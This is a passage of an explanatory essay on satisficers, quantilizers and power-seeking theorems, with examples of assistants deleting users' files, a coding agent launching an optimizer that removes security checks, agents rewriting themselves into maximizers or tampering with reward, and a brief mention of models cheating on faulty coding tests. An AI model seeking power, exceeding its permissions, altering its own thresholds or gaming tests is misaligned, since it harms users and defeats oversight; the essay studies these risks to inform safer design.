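The counting argument relies on two facts about the satisficer. If two fruits swap utilities, they also swap their chances of being picked. And adding options to a set never lowers the chance that the pick falls in that set. The argument then runs as follows:

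1. Take any assignment of utilities that makes Frank likelier to take the cherry than the apple and banana combined.
2. Swap the cherry's utility with the apple's. The apple now has the chance that the cherry had, so Frank probably won't take the cherry.
3. Go back and swap the cherry's utility with the banana's instead. This gives another assignment under which he probably won't take the cherry.
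4. No assignment can come up twice in this way, because after the apple swap the apple beats the other two fruits combined, and after the banana swap the banana does.

So for every assignment that favors the cherry, at least two favor the other fruits. None of the steps requires Frank to maximize anything.

The same counting applies to choices about power. In the video game Pac-Man, going one way might lead straight into a ghost and end the game, while going the other way leads to many possible endings. If survival allows 500 outcomes for each one that death allows, and the outcomes can be swapped like the fruits, then at least 500 versions of a utility function favor survival for each one that favors death.

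Turner thinks many people overlook part of the risk when they expect an AI system to be much safer if its goal is 100 paperclips instead of as many as possible, because most possible futures, including most of those with at least 100 paperclips, might require the system to gain power first. He thinks agents that choose by expected utility are dangerous mainly because they are so easy to point at the wrong thing, and that a lower target doesn't change this.

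### The theorem and the rules it covers

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a general version in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They call the set of all rearrangements of a utility function its orbit, so the six assignments of fruit utilities form one orbit. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. Suppose each version that favors A can be rearranged into n different versions that favor B, and no two starting versions lead to the same result. Then in every orbit, the versions that favor B outnumber those that favor A by at least n to one.

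The condition holds for many rules when B contains n copies of A, meaning that relabeling outcomes can turn A into n separate parts of B without changing the full list of options. Turner and Tadepalli prove it for these rules, among others:

- Take the option with the highest expected utility, or the lowest.
- Pick at random, with odds that rise exponentially with expected utility.
- Draw k options uniformly at random and take the best, which is best-of-n with a uniform proposer.
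- Pick uniformly among the options that reach a threshold.
- Pick from the top fraction q of options, which is a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution.

The proof also covers any other rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. Flipping a coin to choose among these rules doesn't avoid the result either.

The guarantee can be weaker than it sounds for satisficers, because the theorem only guarantees a ratio between the versions that favor B and those that favor A, and it still holds if nearly all versions are ties. With a threshold of 3 in the fruit example, only two of the six versions favor the larger set, and the other four are ties. A caption in the paper gives the share favoring the larger set as two thirds for both satisficers and maximizers, but the paper's numbers for the satisficer give one third.

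The result also depends on the system choosing an outcome and steering towards it, which takes some skill. A Pac-Man player who presses buttons at random soon dies, but one who picks an ending at random and steers towards it usually has to survive the first level, because most endings come later. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination.

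Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game that is hard for AI systems. Far more game screens are reachable by leaving the first room than by staying in it, so an agent that picks which screen to end on will usually leave. But DQN, an early deep-learning system for playing games, never learned to leave the room, whatever reward it got for the items it collected. They speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, meaning that changing the reward can more easily redirect them. If so, the limitations that protect people from weak agents will disappear as the agents improve.

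### A proposer with ordinary habits

The theorem is consistent with the harm bound for threshold acceptance, which limits the chance of a bad action to b/p, the base rate of bad actions divided by the acceptance rate. The bound depends on how often the proposer drafts bad actions. If every large folder on the drive is equally likely to be the next draft, b is 96%, so the bound is at least 96%, which is too high to be useful.

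Turner names imitation as a way to avoid this problem. A system that has learned to copy people tends to do what people do, and giving it a new utility function doesn't change that. Suppose the assistant's proposer has learned how people usually clear a drive, so that 199 out of 200 of its qualifying drafts delete caches or installers. Threshold acceptance then destroys someone's work 0.5% of the time, compared with 96% if every qualifying draft were equally likely to be picked, with the same target and evaluator.

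The fruit example shows how this interacts with the threshold. Suppose the cherry stands for an ordinary action that needs no extra power, and the proposer suggests it 98% of the time and each of the other fruits 1% of the time. The table gives the chance that the system takes the apple or banana if it draws until something passes, averaged over the six assignments of utilities.

| Threshold | Uniform proposer | Proposer that usually suggests the cherry |
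|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 2% |
| 3 | 67% | 34% |
| 7 | 67% | 67% |

The threshold has a large effect when the proposer is biased, but none on average when it is uniform. A lenient threshold leaves most of the proposer's bias in place, while the strictest one removes it because the system keeps drawing until the rare fruit turns up. Capping the number of draws prevents most of this. With a threshold of 7 and at most ten draws, the system takes the apple or banana on about 6% of runs, and it usually gives up when the cherry isn't good enough and no early draw is acceptable.

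This favors accepting a good-enough action when the proposer has ordinary habits. How ordinary a modern proposer's habits are depends on its training. Training a system to imitate limits what it can do. For example, Turner points out that it may be hard to get a backflip out of a perfect imitator of someone who can't do one. Developers want systems that can do new things, so they also train them to complete tasks, which makes them easier to direct at many different outcomes. A proposer with both kinds of training falls somewhere between the table's two columns.

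### Does counting possible goals predict anything?

The theorem counts rearrangements of an agent's values, and most of these are hypothetical because a developer builds an agent with one set of values. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the rearrangements reveal little about what the agent will do. Thorstad, a philosopher, would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If one adds blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values favor a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. He expects something similar of a capable AI system with reasonably good training, because its values would not be a random rearrangement either.

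One reply, based on Turner's case, is that designers make mistakes, and the more ways there are to get a goal wrong, the more likely they are to get it wrong. This reply works if the mistakes are spread fairly evenly over the possible rearrangements, but the theorem doesn't show that they are.

Thorstad's objection has less force against a satisficer that picks evenly among the options that qualify. Even with a single, fixed utility function, its chance of doing harm depends directly on how many of those options are harmful. The drive example involves no change in values. A real assistant is protected in that example because its proposer doesn't suggest every large folder equally often.

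Arguments that count states also depend on which states are included. Thorstad imagines replacing an agent's "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the power-seeking theorems imply that the agent will tend to enter it, which gives developers an easy way to make agents harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all the Dreamland states are much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its behavior.

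A defender of the theorems could answer that realistic goals, such as earning money, distinguish between the things an agent can do with power but not between sheep. That is plausible, but it is a substantive assumption about the agent's goals, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to need few such assumptions. The drive example has the same weakness. If the list of plans included 10,000 orders in which to delete the cached files, picking one uniformly at random would destroy someone's work only about 2% of the time.

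### From keeping options open to doing harm

The theorems most directly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad argues that showing AI agents would permanently disempower humanity takes much more. Money would help most people reach their goals, but few would rob a bank for it, because they also care about other people and the law. He cites another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

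This is a strong objection to any quick argument from the theorems to catastrophe. It matters less to the designer of an office assistant, who would count one lost project folder as a failure. The bank example also differs from the drive example because people have other values that restrain them, and a score for free disk space includes none of those values.

Thorstad thinks language models may provide the missing restraint. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that such models have ordinary habits, but it is only one answer in a conversation. The models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's coding tests usually recognized the faulty test, so a model can describe a problem accurately and still draft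 a plan that exploits it.

In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design an agent, and that they show at most that designers have to use some judgment. This is useful for threshold rules because a designer might otherwise expect a modest target to make that judgment unnecessary.

### Agents that are easy to please

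*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the idea that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney considers maximizers whose goals are unknown, with every outcome equally likely to be the one they want. Such an agent is more likely to choose one path over another if the first offers every lottery over outcomes that the second does, plus others. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what these agents will choose.

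A version of Tarsney's example with ten possible outcomes shows that the agents he calls easy to please and hard to please want different kinds of power. An agent can either rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An easy-to-please agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 does better by ruling out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of about 0.92. A hard-to-please agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 does better by raising the chance of that outcome, which gives it 0.25 instead of 0.11.

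A satisficer with a low threshold resembles the agent that is easy to please, although his theorems don't cover it. It accepts nearly every outcome and needs only enough influence to avoid the rest. He also notes that most maximizers would be tempted by near-absolute power unless they already expected to do very well without it or seeking it had very serious drawbacks. An agent with an easy target is in roughly the first situation, since it can expect to meet the target without much power. So if the agent seeks power only when it has a reason to, a modest target often removes that reason.

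Turner's satisficer ends up with power, even without a reason to seek it, because most of the outcomes it finds acceptable require power. The two accounts differ on how a satisficer chooses among acceptable options, which Armstrong found the definition leaves open.

Tarsney expects the theorems to predict little in a world of many comparable agents, where seeking power has risks and other drawbacks, and to predict more if some agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An assistant with a few office permissions is far from having such a chance.

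### Turner's later view

Turner now puts much less weight on his own results. He thinks the focus on optimal behavior is misleading and says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking. He has also called the counting arguments in two of his papers irrelevant.

He argues against counting with the example of a neural network that learns four-digit addition from 992 examples. Almost every function that fits those examples gets most other sums wrong. If training picked evenly among the functions that fit, the network would almost never learn to add, but trained networks do generalize to new sums. Training strongly favors some functions over others, so we can't judge how likely it is to produce a dangerous one by counting the dangerous possibilities.

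He has not abandoned the theorems altogether. He wrote that the 2022 results are informative about systems that choose plans by their consequences, such as how many diamonds each plan would yield. He doubts that ordinary training produces schemers, but he still worries about people who build a language model into an agent and instruct it to carry out a large project. An outer loop that samples plans and scores their results is choosing by consequences. His change of mind concerns what training puts into the model that proposes plans, so it gives no assurance about a loop that searches hard for a particular result.

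### What a designer should inspect

The designer can start by checking the proposer, because it determines which acceptable action the system is likely to take. This involves collecting drafts that pass and sorting them by what they would do instead of by their wording. In the drive example, the designer would count how many would delete someone's work. The designer can also look for steps that give the assistant more power, such as requesting administrator rights, copying passwords or changing a setting that lets people interrupt it. Steps like these help with many tasks, so they can appear in passing drafts whatever the score measures.

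Turner suggests testing retargetability directly, by training agents on a variety of rewards in simulated environments. A designer could run a smaller version by giving the assistant unrelated tasks in a sandbox, such as clearing files, booking rooms and drafting a budget. If the assistant asks for wider access in all of them, the habit doesn't come from any one task. The designer learns most by repeating the test after training that rewards the proposer for finishing tasks, because that training is likely to weaken its ordinary habits.

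The designer can also inspect the score by asking, for each kind of plan that passes, what could change without changing the score. If the score measures disk space freed, deleting a folder of old installers scores the same as deleting a thesis folder of the same size, so no threshold on that score can separate the two. The designer has to add a separate check, such as rejecting any plan that deletes files someone has opened in the past year, or take away the assistant's permission to delete other people's files. Removing the permission works even if the assistant proposes a harmful plan and the check misses it. A penalty for harm within the score is weaker protection, because a plan's usefulness can outweigh it.

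Nobody can list every harm in advance. A person clearing a drive avoids many mistakes that no instruction mentions, and a proposer that has learned from such people avoids some of them too. To avoid harms missing from the list, the designer depends on those habits and on a target that ordinary plans can meet, such as 5 GB rather than 50 GB in the drive example.

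## Whether an agent that settles for good enough becomes a maximizer

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that designers should expect a satisficer, an agent that settles for good enough, to rebuild itself as a maximizer. He later listed this among the acceptable plans for a satisficer. If his 2011 argument is right, a modest target protects people only until the agent learns to rewrite itself.

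### Armstrong's argument

Write U for the satisficer's utility, such as the number of paperclips it makes. The argument has four steps:

1. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So a world that contains a maximizer of U has at least as much expected U as the same world with a satisficer in its place.
2. Suppose the satisficer has a strategy that would reach its target. It could instead turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer carry out that strategy or a better one. By step 1, this also reaches the target.
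3. The strategy may be complicated, while an agent that already improves itself may find it simple to become a maximizer. Rewriting itself is then the easier way to reach the target.
4. So unless the designer has banned every variant of this move, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

Armstrong allows one exception to step 1: others may punish an agent for being a maximizer. A commenter thought this could matter, because a satisficer that makes modest demands would face less opposition. Step 1 is otherwise hard to fault, but it concerns only U. If U leaves out something people care about, a maximizer may achieve a higher U in ways that leave them worse off.

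Step 3 also assumes that the agent has access to its own code, has a working method for building a maximizer, and favors easy routes over hard ones. The definition of a satisficer doesn't require any of these.

### Sally at the game show

A commenter called BruceyB found a case in which switching is the only acceptable plan. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is nine expected paperclips, is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she turns them down.

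Before the toss, Sally works out her expected prize. As a satisficer she would take the nine, because nine meets her target, and her expected prize would be half of 8 plus half of 9, or 8.5, which is below the target. As a maximizer she would take the ten, and her expected prize would be half of 8 plus half of 10, or 9. That meets the target, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

Her trouble comes from applying the target again at each decision. Before the toss she needs the ten to make up for the possible eight, but once she has won, nine is good enough again. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that chose a whole strategy in advance would not need to rewrite itself, because it would decide to refuse the first prize and then do so. Armstrong took this as further support, since such an agent already behaves like a maximizer in many situations. A third commenter replied that such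 an agent can still choose in its ordinary way whenever several strategies reach the target.

The example also sets the target at the most Sally can get. With a target of 8.5 she has no reason to change, and with 8.75 she would only have to refuse the nine half the time. Even at 9, she needs only a rule for this one prize. An agent is under the most pressure to become a maximizer when it can barely reach its target, which is another reason to choose a target that ordinary plans can meet.

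### Permission and preference

When ordinary plans reach the target, the argument shows only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable. One commenter asked why a satisficer already above its target wouldn't just stay a satisficer. The reply was that it has no motive to stay one either, because it looks only for an action that is good enough now. Requiring that its expected utility never later fall below the target doesn't help, because the agent could blind itself or switch itself off so that no new information would lower its expectations.

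Armstrong stated the point more exactly in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017). If a maximizer prefers one plan to another, the preferred plan has the higher expected U, so it meets the satisficer's target whenever the other plan does. A satisficer can therefore always do what a maximizer would do. The reverse doesn't hold, because a maximizer rejects an acceptable plan when there is a better one.

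A maximizer has no reason to switch back to settling for good enough, so even a small chance of becoming one at each decision adds up. Suppose that one in 1,000 of an agent's acceptable plans is to become a maximizer, and that the agent is equally likely to pick any of them. The chance that it has switched is 0.1% after one decision, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. If the agent's habits make it choose that plan only once in a billion decisions on average, the chance after 1,000 decisions is one in a million. The word "want" in Armstrong's title, "Satisficers want to become maximisers", is therefore too strong in most cases. The danger depends on how often the agent considers the plan and how it chooses among plans that are good enough.

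Another argument for expecting maximizers doesn't involve agents rewriting themselves. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* examines the claim that someone can lead any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility through a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. On this view, sophisticated systems will avoid such losses, so they will act as maximizers. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips might trade twelve for eleven, eleven for ten and ten for nine, since each result is good enough. But it would stop there, so it would lose only the paperclips above its target. That might put it at a serious disadvantage in competition with other agents, but it does little harm to the user of an office assistant.

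### A cap on the expectation or an expectation of the cap

Much of the dispute in the comments on Armstrong's 2011 post was about what "satisficer" means. His satisficer caps its expected output, so it is satisfied once it expects to make nine paperclips on average. A commenter found it more natural to cap the output first and then take the expectation, so that paperclips after the ninth add no value. The table compares the two definitions for a target of nine.

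| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expectation, capped at 9 | Expectation of output capped at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine for certain | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Ten with a 90% chance | 9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 10^101 with a chance of 10^−100 | 10 | 9 | almost 0 |

The first kind of agent finds all three plans equally good, including the gamble that will almost certainly produce nothing. The second kind chooses the plan that guarantees nine. It also has no reason to rewrite itself at the game show, because it counts a prize of ten as nine, so its expected prize is 8.5 whether or not it does.

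An agent whose utility function stops rising at nine paperclips is still a maximizer. Once it has nine, it can raise its expected utility slightly by checking that they are really there, and Armstrong imagined it counting them obsessively. Gaining more resources would also make it a little surer. A designer can instead cap the output at nine and have the agent accept any plan whose expected capped output reaches, say, eight. That agent rejects plans that rely on a small chance of a huge output, and it doesn't have to keep counting its paperclips, but it may still accept a plan that turns it into a maximizer.

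An evaluator that estimates a plan's average result may pass one that nearly always fails but very rarely produces a huge gain, while an evaluator that estimates the probability of success would reject it.

### Agents that aim for a range

Armstrong kept looking for a satisficer that would not become a maximizer. LessWrong's *Satisficer* page lists three of his designs from March and April 2015. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), he added an upper limit, so that the satisficer acts to keep its expected utility U between two values. This doubly bounded satisficer generally won't turn itself into a maximizer of U, because a maximizer would probably exceed the upper limit.

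His illustration is an agent that sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and has to keep one. Choosing at random gives 1/2 on average, and always keeping the higher number gives 2/3. An agent with a narrow range around 1/2 can choose at random, while one with a narrow range around 2/3 has to maximize. Between these, an agent could keep the higher number when both are above 1/2 and otherwise choose at random. No natural utility function would lead a maximizer to behave this way. (The policy averages 25/48, or about 0.52. The post gives 19/48, which seems to be a slip.)

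An agent that settles for good enough can behave strangely. *Agents that don't become maximisers* describes an agent that aims for an average prize between 4 and 6. The prizes are 0, 5 and 10, and someone removes one at random before the agent chooses. Any consistent ranking of the prizes without ties gives an average outside that range. An agent that takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0 averages exactly 5. So does one that takes the 5 whenever it is available and tosses a coin otherwise.

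The main weakness, which Armstrong saw himself, is that an upper limit on the average still allows a mixture of an extreme plan and a useless one. Suppose the assistant from the previous section has to free between 4 and 6 GB on average. It could wipe a 500 GB drive 1% of the time and do nothing the other 99%, which frees 5 GB on average.

Such an agent may also avoid new information, because it can push the agent's expectation out of the range. If the agent can't rewrite itself first, it may not check whether its plan worked. When there is no uncertainty, the doubly bounded satisficer can become a maximizer of a different function, one that equals 1 inside the range and 0 outside it. A commenter on one of the 2017 posts concedes that the design is highly unstable and that the agent will usually rewrite itself into something else.

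### What a quantilizer would build

An agent can also build a maximizer to reach its target without modifying itself. A commenter under the 2011 post thought this was the real problem, because building a helper that gathers resources is often a simple way to reach a target, and the helper may keep gathering them after the target is met.

MIRI suggested that quantilizers might avoid becoming maximizers. A quantilizer imitates, for example, the top tenth of what people ordinarily do, and maximizing isn't necessarily a good way to do that, even though it is a good way to reach a target. If handing a decision to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer will rarely do it, even when it would raise the quantilizer's expected utility.

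This protection comes from the base distribution alone. *Embedded Agency* says a design "tiles" if it reproduces itself when an agent improves itself or builds another agent. It argues that quantilization is unlikely to tile, because a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. If the base distribution is equally likely to suggest building a quantilizer and building a maximizer, the maximizer will rank higher by expected utility, for the reason Armstrong gave in step 1. If only one of the two reaches the top fraction, it will be the maximizer.

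The harm bound from the section on selection strength limits how often a quantilizer builds a maximizer. If one in 10,000 actions from the base distribution builds one, a 0.1-quantilizer will do so in at most one in 1,000 decisions on average. But the bound doesn't cover what the maximizer does next, because the maximizer's actions don't come from the base distribution.

*Embedded Agency* reports that the mathematical results on how an agent can trust a future self it can't fully predict so far cover only limited kinds of agent. Satisficers aiming for a threshold are one of these kinds, which gives them an advantage. But an agent that trusts its future self without good reason can fall into the procrastination paradox, putting a task off forever because it can always do it later. A satisficer seems especially exposed to this, because if it expects its future self to reach the target, doing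 nothing today is already good enough.

### A coded rule that launches an optimizer

The arguments about self-rewriting don't apply directly to a threshold rule written in ordinary code around a model. That code has no utility function and doesn't evaluate plans for changing itself. It can still carry out an action the model proposes that changes the threshold, if the system has permission to edit the file that holds it, so the developer should withhold that permission.

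The loop can also carry out a draft that starts an optimizer. Suppose someone asks a coding assistant to cut a web page's load time from four seconds to under two. One draft compresses the images. Another starts a script that tries changes to the site all night and keeps whichever version loads fastest. The evaluator predicts that both will bring the page under two seconds, so both pass. The script reaches the target within minutes but keeps running, and by morning it has removed the images, the accessibility features and a security check because each slowed the page down.

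A strict target favors drafts that start an optimizer. Suppose 1% of the assistant's drafts do this, and 95% of those pass however strict the target is. If half of the other drafts pass, about 2% of accepted drafts start an optimizer. If the developer tightens the target until only 2% of the other drafts pass, that share rises to about 32%.

An evaluator that scores only the predicted loading time can't tell the two drafts apart. It would also have to check:

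- whether the action starts something that will go on choosing actions, such as another AI agent or a scheduled script
- what the new process aims for, and what makes it stop
- whether its later actions come back to the evaluator before they take effect
- whether it can change the threshold, the evaluator, the logs or its own permissions.

The third check matters most. A route planner or a spreadsheet solver also searches for the best answer, but it returns that answer as just another candidate action. The overnight script would be much safer if it returned its ten fastest versions for someone to judge. An evaluator may still miss an optimizer buried inside a long draft. The developer can reduce the damage by giving every process the assistant starts a time limit and only the permissions its task needs.

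### Twenty mild filters in a row

An agent can still come to act like a maximizer without changing its rule, by applying a mild rule many times. For example, an assistant fills in the 20 lines of a project budget, and its drafts for each line are equally likely to round the estimate up or down by $500. The evaluator favors low budgets and passes only the drafts that round down. Half the drafts pass (p = 0.5), so no draft becomes more than twice as likely.

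Without the evaluator, the assistant would round all 20 lines down in about one budget in a million (1 in 2^20). With the evaluator, it does so every time, and the budget comes out $10,000 too low. Rounding one line down is harmless, so checking any single step would reveal no problem.

The density ratio of a whole sequence is the product of the ratios at each step, so if every step passes a share p of drafts, a particular sequence of T steps can become up to (1/p)^T times as likely. The risk of harm that takes only one bad step grows much more slowly. The chance that at least one of 20 steps is bad is at most the sum of the limits for each step, or 20 × b/p, where b is the base rate of bad drafts. The table uses b = 1/10,000.

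| Drafts that pass at each step | Largest ratio for one step | Largest ratio for a 20-step sequence | Chance of any bad step, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01 | 1.2 | 0.20% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 8.2 | 0.22% |
| 50% | 2 | about 1 million | 0.40% |
| 10% | 10 | 10^20 | 2% |

The last column uses a base rate of one in 10,000 at every step, regardless of where the earlier steps led. Selection can change that rate, for example by steering an assistant into a folder where deletions are a natural next step.

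Which column matters depends on the harm. Deleting a colleague's appointment takes one action, while leaking a private document may take a read, a copy and an e-mail, each ordinary on its own. In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) compared limits on harmful steps with limits on harmful runs, using recorded runs of two tool-using agents. A gate could keep the share of harmful steps within its limit and still leave the share of harmful runs at 13% to 23%, the same as with no gate. They recommend setting the threshold by the harm done in the whole run up to the point where the gate stops it.

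### Judging whole plans

The developer could instead apply one threshold to complete plans written by the proposer. If one plan in ten passes, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the proposer, however many steps it has. To keep the same limit while filtering each step of a 20-step plan, the developer would have to pass about 89% of drafts at each step.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that strategies for tampering with an agent's own reward signal may be comparatively rare, because overriding a sensor may take a very deliberate sequence of actions. A rule that selects mildly among whole strategies can preserve this natural protection, but a rule that selects at every step can make such a sequence a million times as likely.

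Judging whole plans takes more drafting than judging each step, though. Suppose the proposer gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time. Only 12% of its complete plans are right throughout, so it has to write about eight plans, or 165 steps, to get a good one. Checking each step and redrafting the failures takes about 22 steps. If the evaluator catches every wrong step, both methods choose among the good plans with the same probabilities, and both make each good plan 8.2 times as likely as it is under the proposer alone. So step-by-step selection isn't wrong in itself, but 20 filters that each pass half of the drafts together pass only about one run in a million, and a developer who looks at one step at a time won't notice how strict the combined filter is.

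A workable compromise is to fix a limit for the whole run and use most of it on the steps that matter most. With a limit of 10, the assistant could choose from the better half of drafts at three important steps, which uses a factor of 2 each time, or 8 in total. At the other 17 steps, it could apply a safety check that rejects only 1% of drafts, bringing the total to about 9.5.

An agent also has to react to events, so a complete plan usually has to say what to do in each situation that might arise. Researchers call such a plan a policy. Carey handled the three simulated tasks this way, ranking whole human runs by total score instead of picking the best moves within each run.

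*Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* shows how to choose a policy for a finite Markov decision process, a model in which the agent moves among a fixed list of states with known probabilities. It treats the hidden harm as an unknown penalty on top of the reward. The computation grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so in this setting quantilizing over policies isn't fundamentally harder than maximizing. But an assistant that reads e-mail and runs code has no such list of states.

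### Passing a target from step to step

Sally could have avoided rewriting herself by adjusting her target as the game went on. At the start, her average prize can be anywhere from 8.5 to 9, depending on her strategy. If she wants an average of 9, she should set a target of 10 after winning and 8 after losing. If 8.75 is enough, her target should be 9.5 after winning and 8 after losing, and she can meet the 9.5 by tossing a coin to choose between the prizes of 9 and 10.

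*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) turns this idea into a general method. The agent's target, called an aspiration, is a set of acceptable values for the expected total of one or more measurements. The agent does not try to maximize any of these totals. For example, an agent buying fruit might aim for exactly ten apples and oranges in total, at no more than €1 each.

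With a single measurement, the method works roughly as follows:

1. Before acting, calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could reach from each state and after each action.
2. Choose a candidate action freely, for example at random.
3. Shift the target, and shrink it if necessary, until it fits what is achievable after that action.
4. If this moves the target too high, also pick an action that would bring it in too low, or the reverse. Choose between the two at random, with odds that keep the average inside the original target.
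5. Carry out the chosen action, see which state results, and set a new target for that state so that the average over all the possible results is still right.
6. Repeat from step 2.

If an assistant must free 5 GB on average, and the action it would choose without that requirement frees 8 GB, it can meet the requirement by choosing with equal probability between that action and one that frees 2 GB.

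Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total always falls within the target, provided the target was achievable at the start. The preparation takes computation proportional to the number of possible transitions between states. With several measurements, the agent also needs reference policies, one more than the number of measurements. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long finding these policies takes, but in tests on random tree-shaped environments, the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of measurements.

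The design differs from a satisficer even when the initial target is only a minimum. The targets can shrink, so a later one may have an upper end below the maximum, which rules out maximizing from then on. An upper end also gives some protection if the agent delegates to a maximizer. A helper that made a million paperclips would miss a target of nine to eleven but meet a plain minimum.

The free choice in step 2 leaves room for safety criteria. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions close to a default policy, perhaps one learned from watching people. They also suggest avoiding states from which the agent could cause disorder in its surroundings, whether through a fault or on purpose. They advise against minimizing any such measure outright, since that would bring back the problems of optimization. Instead, they suggest choosing at random with odds that favor safer actions.

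The guarantee holds only if the agent has a correct model of its environment, and the environment has finitely many states and never returns to one it has left. The paper suggests that learning could replace the exact model and reports encouraging early results with one measurement, but the guarantee doesn't cover a model with errors.

The guarantee also concerns averages, so wiping a 500 GB drive 1% of the time still meets a target of 5 GB. A designer can add a second measurement that counts the runs that wipe the drive and require its average to stay below, say, one in 10,000. This works for any event the designer has thought of and the model can predict. A commenter under Armstrong's 2011 post was more hopeful about giving an agent many targets at once. If the things people value tend to go together, as a critic of siren worlds also argued, an agent that has to satisfy all the targets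 would find it harder to neglect something that isn't on the list. Armstrong replied that several targets can always be combined into one, which is true but doesn't answer the commenter's point.
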